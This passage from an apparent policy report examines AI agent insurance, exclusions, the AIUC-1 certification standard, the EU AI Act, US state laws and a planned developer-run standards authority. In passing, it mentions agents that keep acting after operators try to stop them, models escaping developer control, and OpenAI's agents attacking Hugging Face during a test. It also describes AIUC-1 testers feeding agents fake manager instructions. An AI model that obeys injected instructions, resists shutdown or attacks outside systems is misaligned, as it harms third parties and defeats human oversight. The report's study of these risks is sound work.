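There is little evidence for the fourth step. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market in which most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through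 general and professional liability policies and that most businesses had not checked theirs. Both articles come from a trade magazine for brokers, and neither gives a count of policies.

CSIS illustrates the retreat with a chart of 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80%, appear as excluded. The chart is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, because the insurance broker Aon produced the original in 2023, two years before Verisk's forms existed. Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with AI. Employment insurance, for example, would not pay for a product recall whatever the cause.

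### Does withdrawing cover make anyone safer?

Exclusions might still change behaviour. On Trout's measure, a firm that loses its cover goes back to the care it would take without insurance. Because it pays for all of its agent's mistakes, it has more reason to prevent them or to use the agent less. It also loses any advice or inspection the insurer would have provided, though an insurer that never asked about AI was providing little of either.

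This works only if the firm knows about the exclusion and could afford to pay for the harm. A small company that could not pay a large judgment has little more to lose without cover, but the people it injures can no longer collect from the insurer. Exclusions therefore do badly on the outsider test, although they protect the insurer very well.

CSIS goes further and argues that, for many businesses, losing insurance amounts to a ban. Some customers do refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on advanced AI more than tripled in 2025, when hardly any of them had insurance that mentioned AI. Most probably had silent cover, or assumed they did, so CSIS's argument won't be tested until companies learn that they have lost it.

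### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI in a report that CSIS dates to October 2025. For each criterion, it rated generative AI as a minimal challenge, some challenge, or a violation of what traditional insurance requires.

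| Criterion | Main concern about generative AI | Rated a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | One fault can disrupt many organisations at once | Yes |
| Average loss | Fines, misinformation and similar incidents can be very costly | Yes |
| Loss frequency | There is little data yet, though enough losses should follow in the medium term | No |
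| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can pay | No |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts | No |
| Public policy | Society may object to cover for harmful or biased content | No |
| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | No |

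CSIS gives two versions of this result. In its key judgments, loss frequency is one of the three failed criteria and the other six are at risk. In its fuller discussion, average loss replaces loss frequency among the failures, five criteria are under strain, and one poses little difficulty. The Geneva Association's own summary supports the fuller discussion on which three fail. The exact count matters less than CSIS's use of it suggests, because the Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion.

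The maximum loss is a problem because many companies rely on the same few AI models. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single defect would hit them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

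CSIS overstates its case on average losses. It lists a C$812 award against Air Canada over its chatbot, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to AI confidently producing false content, but criminals used a deepfake to deceive Arup's staff, and Anthropic's settlement concerned its copying of books. An insurer can treat fraud, copyright and chatbot errors as separate risks, each with a narrower range of losses, though it would still have few past claims to work from.

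Information asymmetry means customers know far more than insurers about their own use of AI. Careless customers may hide their carelessness, and the riskiest may be the keenest to buy cover. The Geneva Association found a hint of the latter in a survey of 600 businesses, where those that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI".

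Insurers may also be too trusting. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though the surveys asked different people different questions.

Agents make these problems worse because they change quickly. Insurers normally offer limited cover at first, collect claims for some years, and expand the cover as they learn. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so past claims involve agents that customers no longer use.

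So far, insurers have reacted more to lawsuits and forecasts than to claims they have paid. US lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but the largest groups included patents, copyright and privacy, and few of these cases involve an agent acting on its own. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Cyber insurers, by contrast, became strict only after two years of heavy ransomware losses.

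### Insurers that do cover AI

A small market is developing for policies that cover AI explicitly.

| Company | What it offers | What it checks or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment if an AI system performs worse than agreed | Its experts examine the system and base the price on its error rate |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for AI errors, underperformance and breaches of regulations | Assesses the customer's AI system |
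| AIUC | Up to $50 million per customer | Has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1 |
| Beazley | Cover from a large established insurer | Asks structured questions about how the customer governs AI |
| CFC | Explicit AI cover added to seven kinds of policy in June 2026 | No AI-specific condition announced with the change |
| AXA XL | An addition to cyber policies, from October 2024 | Available only to companies that build or run their own generative AI |

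Munich Re has sold its AI insurance, aiSure, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a measure of performance, such as the share of decisions an AI system gets wrong, and set a limit. If the limit is 2% and the system makes errors in 5% of cases, Munich Re pays for the resulting loss, and nobody has to sue first. One of the systems it insures screens mortgage applications, a narrow task with answers that someone can check. A single error rate is much harder to define for an agent that handles whatever its user asks for.

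This kind of policy gives the AI's maker a reason to measure the AI's errors and keep them low. But in its basic form, the policy pays only for the customer's own financial loss. If the system wrongly refused someone a mortgage, that person would get nothing.

Explicit cover doesn't always come with safety conditions. A policy can state that it covers AI losses, which gives customers certainty without making them more careful. Beazley's questions are a condition of cover, but cyber insurers used similar questionnaires for years and seldom checked the answers.

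AXA XL's restriction leaves out most of the companies that might want its cover, because many more companies use another company's model than have their own. Unlike a business with its own model, one that uses ChatGPT cannot show an insurer how the model was trained. Insurers therefore find it easiest to cover customers who control the technology.

### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

AIUC comes closest to setting rules for agents the way the card networks did for card data. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard that companies can have their agents certified against. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

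Some of the requirements concern paperwork and management, such as a plan for when an agent gives harmful answers. Others require the company to limit what data the agent collects and which tools it may use without permission. Outside testers then try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, and check whether it makes things up, produces harmful content or misuses its tools. For example, an agent with access to a refund system should refuse a customer who types in a fake instruction from the manager.

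A certificate lasts a year, but the company has to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. This is an improvement on PCI DSS, the card data standard, where many companies let precautions lapse between annual assessments. Frequent testing is necessary because a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight, though a change made a week after one quarterly test could still go unchecked until the next.

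The policyholder CSIS names is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and agents that talk to customers by phone. ElevenLabs had its voice agents certified under AIUC-1 before it bought the insurance. The $50 million CSIS reports is the most coverage AIUC will sell any customer, and ElevenLabs may have bought less. The policy is partly a sales tool for a company like ElevenLabs, because a bank or hospital is more likely to use an agent that an insurer has agreed to cover.

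AIUC writes the standard and sells the insurance. To the extent that it shares in the losses, a lenient certificate could cost it money, so it has more reason to be strict than the PCI scanners that certified a deliberately flawed shop. But it also earns more by certifying more companies and persuading them that they need AI insurance. If other insurers carry most of the risk, they have the stronger reason to insist on strict tests.

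AIUC-1 does better than most private rules on the outsider test. Its section on society requires companies to guard against people using their agents for cyberattacks or to help make weapons, both of which would mainly hurt outsiders. On the harm test, the standard is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Companies that volunteer for certification are probably more careful to begin with, so a useful study would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones.

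### When insurance makes companies more careful

Trout, who works for AIUC, has a general two-step theory of when insurers reduce harm. The first step is to ask why a company would take too little care without insurance. It might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, underestimate rare disasters, count on a government bailout, or rush to beat competitors. Insurance can reduce harm only where such problems exist, because otherwise the company would already be careful enough.

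The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct the problem in practice, which depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer, and on how insurers compete. If an insurer can lose customers by asking hard questions, as cyber insurers did in the 2010s, it may not correct the problem even if it could.

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. If an agent keeps booking the wrong flights, its users will switch to another, so the maker has a reason to improve it even without insurance. The maker faces less market pressure if the agent breaks into a stranger's server, because the stranger isn't a customer who can leave. People also tend to misjudge dangers they have rarely seen.

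Trout applies this to the companies that develop the most advanced AI. He sees strong potential for insurance to reduce harm there, because the companies are racing for customers, safety research by one helps its rivals, and a serious accident at one would damage them all. But he concludes that this benefit is unlikely to appear by default. It would require compulsory insurance designed to bring about a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally owned jointly by the developers. With only one insurer, developers could not switch to a laxer rival.

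Trout's job gives him an interest in concluding that insurance can make AI safer. He states that AIUC did not fund the research, which had support from two AI safety organisations. One of his findings is also awkward for his employer. He finds that insurance has much less potential to improve safety for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own buyers, and much of the cover that businesses now buy for agents is for these risks.

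Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law professors, are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout cites their article for the criticism that insurers underprice risk to win customers and encourage box-ticking, and for cases in which insurers failed to coordinate. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, so the disagreement is over how often and under what conditions.

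In a 2025 paper that CSIS discusses, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed as private regulators. They want public regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, so that safety does not depend on insurers collecting the data themselves.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout's proposal for a single insurer is meant to remove the competition that Abraham and Schwarcz blame for many failures. Both accounts predict weak results in the 2026 market, where many insurers compete and no law requires AI cover. The exclusions fit that prediction, since an insurer can protect itself far more cheaply by excluding a risk than by teaching thousands of customers to manage it.

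### A plan to make agents insurable

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed plan for changing this. It describes an "AI insurance stack" of eight parts: incident data, catastrophe models, standards, contract wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring, and claims handling. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer a single enterprise billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they build these parts together.

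Many of the plan's authors would benefit from a larger market. Four of the 37 work for AIUC, five for the insurers QBE and Generali, and five for the brokers Aon and Tysers. One is from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Others come from universities and research institutes, including Sasha Romanosky of RAND, who led the study that found that cyber insurers asked little about security. According to the plan, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

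Its most useful idea is to set premiums by testing the agent instead of waiting for claims. Suppose an agent handles a million customer requests a year, and tests suggest that one request in 100,000 leads to a mistake that costs $20,000 on average. The expected loss is $200,000 a year (10 × $20,000), and a safeguard that halves the error rate should halve the part of the premium that covers this loss. The insurer could rerun the tests whenever the agent changes.

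The $20,000 is the weak point because tests can count mistakes but cannot easily show what the worst one would cost. Tests also reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. Trout and colleagues warn that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, so the most expensive incidents may be getting worse.

The plan also advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the underlying model, because one such failure could hit thousands of customers at once. Even if insurers followed the plan in full, ordinary policies would therefore not cover the risk that most needs attention. For the largest disasters, the plan relies on special institutions and government backstops.

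### Two markets at the end of 2026

Specialist insurers are setting conditions. One set, AIUC-1, is a detailed safety standard with regular testing. It binds only companies that want the certificate or the cover, and no law or dominant customer yet requires either. The largest coverage limits that CSIS reports in this market are between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

Insurers that sell ordinary business policies reach far more companies but have asked much less of them. Most have set no conditions for agents. They have prepared exclusions for AI, but there is no evidence that most have added them to most of their policies. Exclusions that aren't in use don't regulate anyone, so CSIS's description of insurance as the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States is premature.

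Customers may have as much influence as insurers on what happens next. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly adopt some form of AI exclusion in most kinds of cover. But she also told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make a policy hard to sell now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Marsh has argued publicly against broad exclusions. As a broker, it has a commercial interest in selling cover, but it makes a good point that AI is hard to separate from the other causes of a loss.

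Tracking the 2027 renewals will require better figures. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurance regulators collect the number of policies that cover AI, the premiums paid and the share of premiums spent on claims. A count of policies that exclude AI would be just as useful, and insurers already have the records to produce one.

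## How far have regulators, standards bodies and AI developers got?

Governments and standards bodies have also been writing rules that affect AI agents. Most of the legally binding rules do not mention agents, and the documents written for agents are mostly voluntary.

| Rule | Names AI agents? | Binding? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | In stages, from February 2025 to August 2028 |
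| European standards supporting the Act | Not among the requested subjects | No, but following them brings a legal benefit | Originally due in April 2025 |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Yes | No | Launched February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific requirements | Only if a contract requires it | Published December 2023 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Yes | No | Published January 2026 |
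| UK Treasury consultation on agentic payments | Yes | No | No UK law for agents' purchases by November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it covers some autonomous conduct | Yes | January 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | No, but it covers AI that acts autonomously | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | January 2027 |

### The EU's AI Act after the delay

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned a short list of practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that seriously harm them. Since August 2025 it has also placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. The makers of the most powerful models must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.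 In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some of the Act's duties apply to agents without naming them. Since August 2026, companies that supply AI meant to deal directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This duty covers an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table.

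The Act's longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee and stop the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

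Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. An agent that books meeting rooms is subject to few legal duties, but the same agent will be high-risk if an employer uses it to rank job applicants. The company that built it may not know how a customer will use it.

The amendment also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Large developers' agents should therefore have one main supervisor in the EU instead of 27 national ones. Within months of the Grok scandal, legislators used the same amendment to ban AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, which shows they can move quickly when a harm is specific and public.

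The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were late. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The first public draft, on quality management, came out for comment only in October 2025, six months after the whole set was originally due. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching part of the Act. The Commission did not ask for a standard on agents, so companies may still have to work out for themselves what human oversight means for software that takes hundreds of steps an hour.

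### Guidance written for agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one of the first government frameworks for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to decide when a person must approve an action. An irreversible step, such as deleting records or sending a payment, is an obvious place to require approval. The framework also advises organisations to test agents before release, monitor them afterwards and train the staff who work with them. It is voluntary, but organisations are still responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

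NIST's initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and includes research into agents' security and identity. NIST began by requesting evidence about attacks on agents, such as hidden instructions in web pages, and asking how a company should identify an agent and control what it may do.

NIST cannot give orders to private companies, but federal agencies must follow its security controls. It has proposed versions of those controls for single AI agents and groups of agents, and these could eventually affect the agencies' contractors too. Texas has given NIST's guidance on generative AI some legal weight, much as Nevada did with PCI DSS. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it otherwise substantially followed that guidance or a comparable framework.

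ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI in general. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and audits itself. It can then pay an outside body for a certificate. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so it does not show that a particular agent can resist an attack. European standard-writers drafted their own document on quality management, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

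The UK Treasury's consultation concerns payments. UK law generally requires multi-factor authentication for online payments and makes banks refund payments the customer did not authorise. Legislators wrote these rules for people who approve payments themselves, so the rules raise the same doubts about agents as the US rules on credit and debit cards.

### American states and an improvised federal veto

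By August 2026, three US states had passed laws on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), according to a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main state measures.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control, but only if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours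 to report an incident.

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do the same. California then made frameworks mandatory but left most of their content to the developers. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less. ARI proposes holding every framework to minimum federal standards, which would leave companies less room to do this.

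AB 316 matters more for everyday agents. If an AI system harms someone, the company that built, modified or used it can no longer defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law does not specify precautions, but it gives companies a reason to take them.

Nearly every state also has a law, based on a model text from 1999, that recognises contracts made by an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. These laws help to settle whether an agent's order can form a contract, but contain little about how careful the agent has to be.

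Congress has not passed a comparable safety law, but the federal government has held back models anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials twice improvised regulation that summer because they feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers can hardly ignore a demand to hold back a model, but they also can't prepare to meet criteria that nobody has published.

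In June 2026, OpenAI offered Congress a plan that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would write the state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. Anthropic and Google published their own blueprints for federal legislation. In August, Congress was still considering several bills.

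### A standards authority founded by the developers

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by them. Hassabis wrote that the new body's funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need expert staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that within a week the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind.

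The government's plan stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

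OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

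Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from that one article, which relied on unnamed sources. The fullest summary is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would have four tasks:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
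- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests. The group had not settled how to divide the work.

The group had discussed people from both political parties for chief executive, chair and other senior posts. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached all of these people. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but Christiano's board seat would make it harder to call him independent.

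Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as judged by a test the authority would write. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

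### What FINRA has that the developers' plan lacks

FINRA is an odd model for a body without government oversight, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. The plan reported in September would copy FINRA's industry funding but not its compulsory membership or public supervisor.

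The authority would also differ from a card network or an insurer because its founders would make rules for themselves. Visa's data security rules apply mainly to merchants and their banks, and an insurer's conditions apply to its customers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to delay any model that fails a test, the delay would hurt their own businesses, while most of the people it protects would have no connection to them.

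The website certificate system is a closer comparison. Certificate authorities help write the rules they must follow, but browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks them. Nobody plays the browser makers' role for AI developers, so a developer could leave the standards authority and still release its model, unless customers, cloud providers or a government refused to deal with the company.

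The founders do have some reason to be strict. A serious accident at one company could bring lawsuits and harsh legislation for all of them, and a shared rule reduces each company's fear of losing customers to less careful rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. He concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult, presumably because of competition law, and would need government support.

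Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting a few large companies write them. Smaller developers have reason to worry, since expensive tests would be harder for them to afford than for Google. The plan's first round may instead cover too few companies. If it leaves out Meta and most developers of open models, it will bind mainly the three that chose to join.

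Others doubt self-regulation altogether. Stan reports that Bill Gates called it insufficient for AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation just to show they are responding to public concern.

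In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Axios found that he, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI all supported outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. The voluntary authority is therefore weaker than what the leaders of its founding companies had proposed. This counts against the suspicion that the companies created it to avoid regulation, although companies can ask for a strict law in public and still lobby over its details.

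### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board. The accord is broader than the developers' plan in that Meta signed it, although Zuckerberg had opposed the standards body. But it is voluntary, and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

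External audits would require someone to decide who is qualified to carry them out, and the standards authority could do that. But neither the accord nor the authority would automatically cover what happens after a business gives a model new tools. Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the incident that alarmed Amodei most, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

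Amodei would place outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, so that they can watch training and testing as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed requiring this by law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the overall pace of development. Anthropic can follow these principles voluntarily, but only legislation could impose them on a competitor that disagrees.

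### Progress by domain

Private companies are clearly ahead in agent payments, where Visa has binding rules written for agents and governments have only older laws that fit agents badly. Public law is ahead in frontier model testing, where the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, more than a year before the three developers' plan became public. In workplace use, the most detailed documents about agents are voluntary, and the EU's strictest duties are still a year away.

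Checking is the weakest part in most domains. Websites can verify a digital signature in a fraction of a second, but judging an agent's behaviour takes skilled people, who are often chosen or paid by the company they are examining.

| Domain | Who has written a rule | Who has a binding one | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent payments | Visa, Mastercard and American Express; Google and others have written protocols | Visa, for companies in its agent programme; older payment laws bind banks | Visa, at certification and at each payment; banks, when a customer disputes one |
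| Website access | Individual websites; an IETF group is drafting a standard for signatures | Each website, for agents it can recognise and block | The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf |
| Data security | The PCI council, ISO and NIST | Card networks, for card data; data protection laws, for personal data | Paid assessors and scanners; regulators, mostly after a breach |
| Workplace use | Singapore, ISO and NIST; AIUC, for agents it certifies | Employment and discrimination laws; the EU, for a few banned uses now and high-risk ones from December 2027 | Paid certifiers, for the voluntary standards; regulators and courts, mostly after a complaint |
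| Frontier model testing | The EU, several US states and the developers; the standards authority is only a plan | The EU; California, which holds developers to their own frameworks | The European Commission; California's attorney general; outside evaluators, where a developer admits them |

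## How much of this private rule-making concerns AI safety?

Most private rules for AI agents deal with who placed an order, whether the customer approved it and which company pays when something goes wrong. AI safety researchers worry more about agents that break into computers, help someone build a weapon or keep acting after their operator tries to stop them. These concerns overlap, since an agent that ignores a spending limit and one that ignores an order to shut down are both exceeding their authority, but a rule can cover spending thoroughly without addressing the other risks.

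### Eight harms and three sets of rules

In the table below, "covered" means a binding rule requires a specific safeguard against the harm. "Partly" means the rule applies only to some cases or binds only companies that volunteer. Paying for harm afterwards does not count, so insurers' conditions count only if they call for a precaution. The quotations about tokens and spending limits come from FBT Gibbons.

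| Harm | Payment rules | Platform rules | Insurers' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Covered: Visa requires identity checks and "use of the provisioned token" | Partly: Apple and Google verify developers | Partly: cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication |
| Data leaks | Partly: PCI DSS protects card data only | Partly: Apple requires permission before an app sends personal data to "third-party AI" | Partly: multi-factor authentication again; AIUC-1 limits what data an agent collects |
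| Bad purchases | Partly: Visa enforces limits, but treats a mistake "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction" | Partly: Anthropic's 2025 directory policy barred tools that move money | Partly: AIUC-1 tests whether an agent makes things up |
| Discrimination | Absent | Partly: Apple bans discriminatory content, but not biased decisions | Partly: AIUC-1 tests for harmful content, which may not reveal biased decisions |
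| Agent exceeds its authority | Covered for payments: Visa's system rejects spending "beyond the consumer's authorized parameters" | Partly: AI companies' directories require labels on tools that change or delete things | Partly: AIUC-1 restricts which tools an agent may use without permission |
| Attacks on outsiders | Absent | Partly: code-sharing sites forbid and remove malicious software | Partly: AIUC-1 requires guards against use in cyberattacks |
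| Catastrophic misuse | Absent, apart from the checks that sanctions law requires | Absent | Partly: AIUC-1 requires guards against help with weapons |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Payment rules cover fraud and overspending well but barely address attacks, weapons or loss of control. Insurance rules cover less than they appear to, because five of the seven "partly" entries in the insurance column depend entirely on AIUC-1, which is voluntary. For weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control, Trout and colleagues look to "purpose-built institutions" rather than ordinary insurance policies.

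The table records whether a requirement exists, not whether it works. It leaves out Apple's ban on non-consensual intimate images because, although the ban protects strangers from a serious harm, that harm usually comes from a person using an app rather than an agent acting alone.

### Why rule-makers stop at their own losses

A company deciding whether a safeguard is worth the money will count its own losses and may also count some of its customers' losses, because customers will pay for protection or leave without it. It has little commercial reason to count losses to strangers unless the law makes it pay for them. A private rule-maker will therefore usually take less care than the efficient level, which Trout defines as the point at which one more dollar of precaution brings society exactly one dollar of benefit.

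Suppose an AI company's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to strangers. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $10 million a year to $2 million, so spending $3 million would save society $8 million. But the company has only $100 million in assets and $50 million of liability cover. If the harm happened, the company would lose everything, its insurer would pay $50 million, and the victims would bear the other $850 million.

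| Who bears the loss | Loss if the harm happens | What the safeguard saves them each year |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $100 million | $0.8 million |
| Its insurer | $50 million | $0.4 million |
| The victims | $850 million | $6.8 million |
| Everyone | $1 billion | $8 million |

The company and its insurer would together spend $3 million to save $1.2 million, so neither wants the safeguard. Even an insurer that knew exactly how well the safeguard worked could offer a discount of only about $400,000. The two would want it if their joint exposure exceeded $375 million ($3 million ÷ 0.008). Economists call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

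The example assumes that courts hold the company responsible for the whole harm, everyone knows the probabilities, the company and insurer care only about average losses, and the safeguard has no other benefits. In practice, victims may struggle to prove what caused their losses. If they won only half the time, the company and insurer's joint saving would drop to $600,000.

Other complications strengthen the incentive for safety. Owners may lose future profits as well as current assets, and bad publicity can hurt a company even if it never pays a victim. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost of one AI accident to OpenAI in the millions within three weeks of the company admitting responsibility.

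A developer the size of Google could easily afford $375 million, so it would buy this safeguard. But the same problem arises with larger harms. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. Few companies could pay for even the direct damage, and courts seldom make a defendant compensate everyone who suffers in a recession.

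The model explains much of the table. If the $1 billion loss were card fraud, banks and merchants would bear nearly all of it, and a card network would willingly require a $3 million safeguard. The model fits AIUC-1 less well, since its safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks mainly protect third parties. AIUC may include them because they cost little to add, or because a bank or hospital would distrust a certificate without them.

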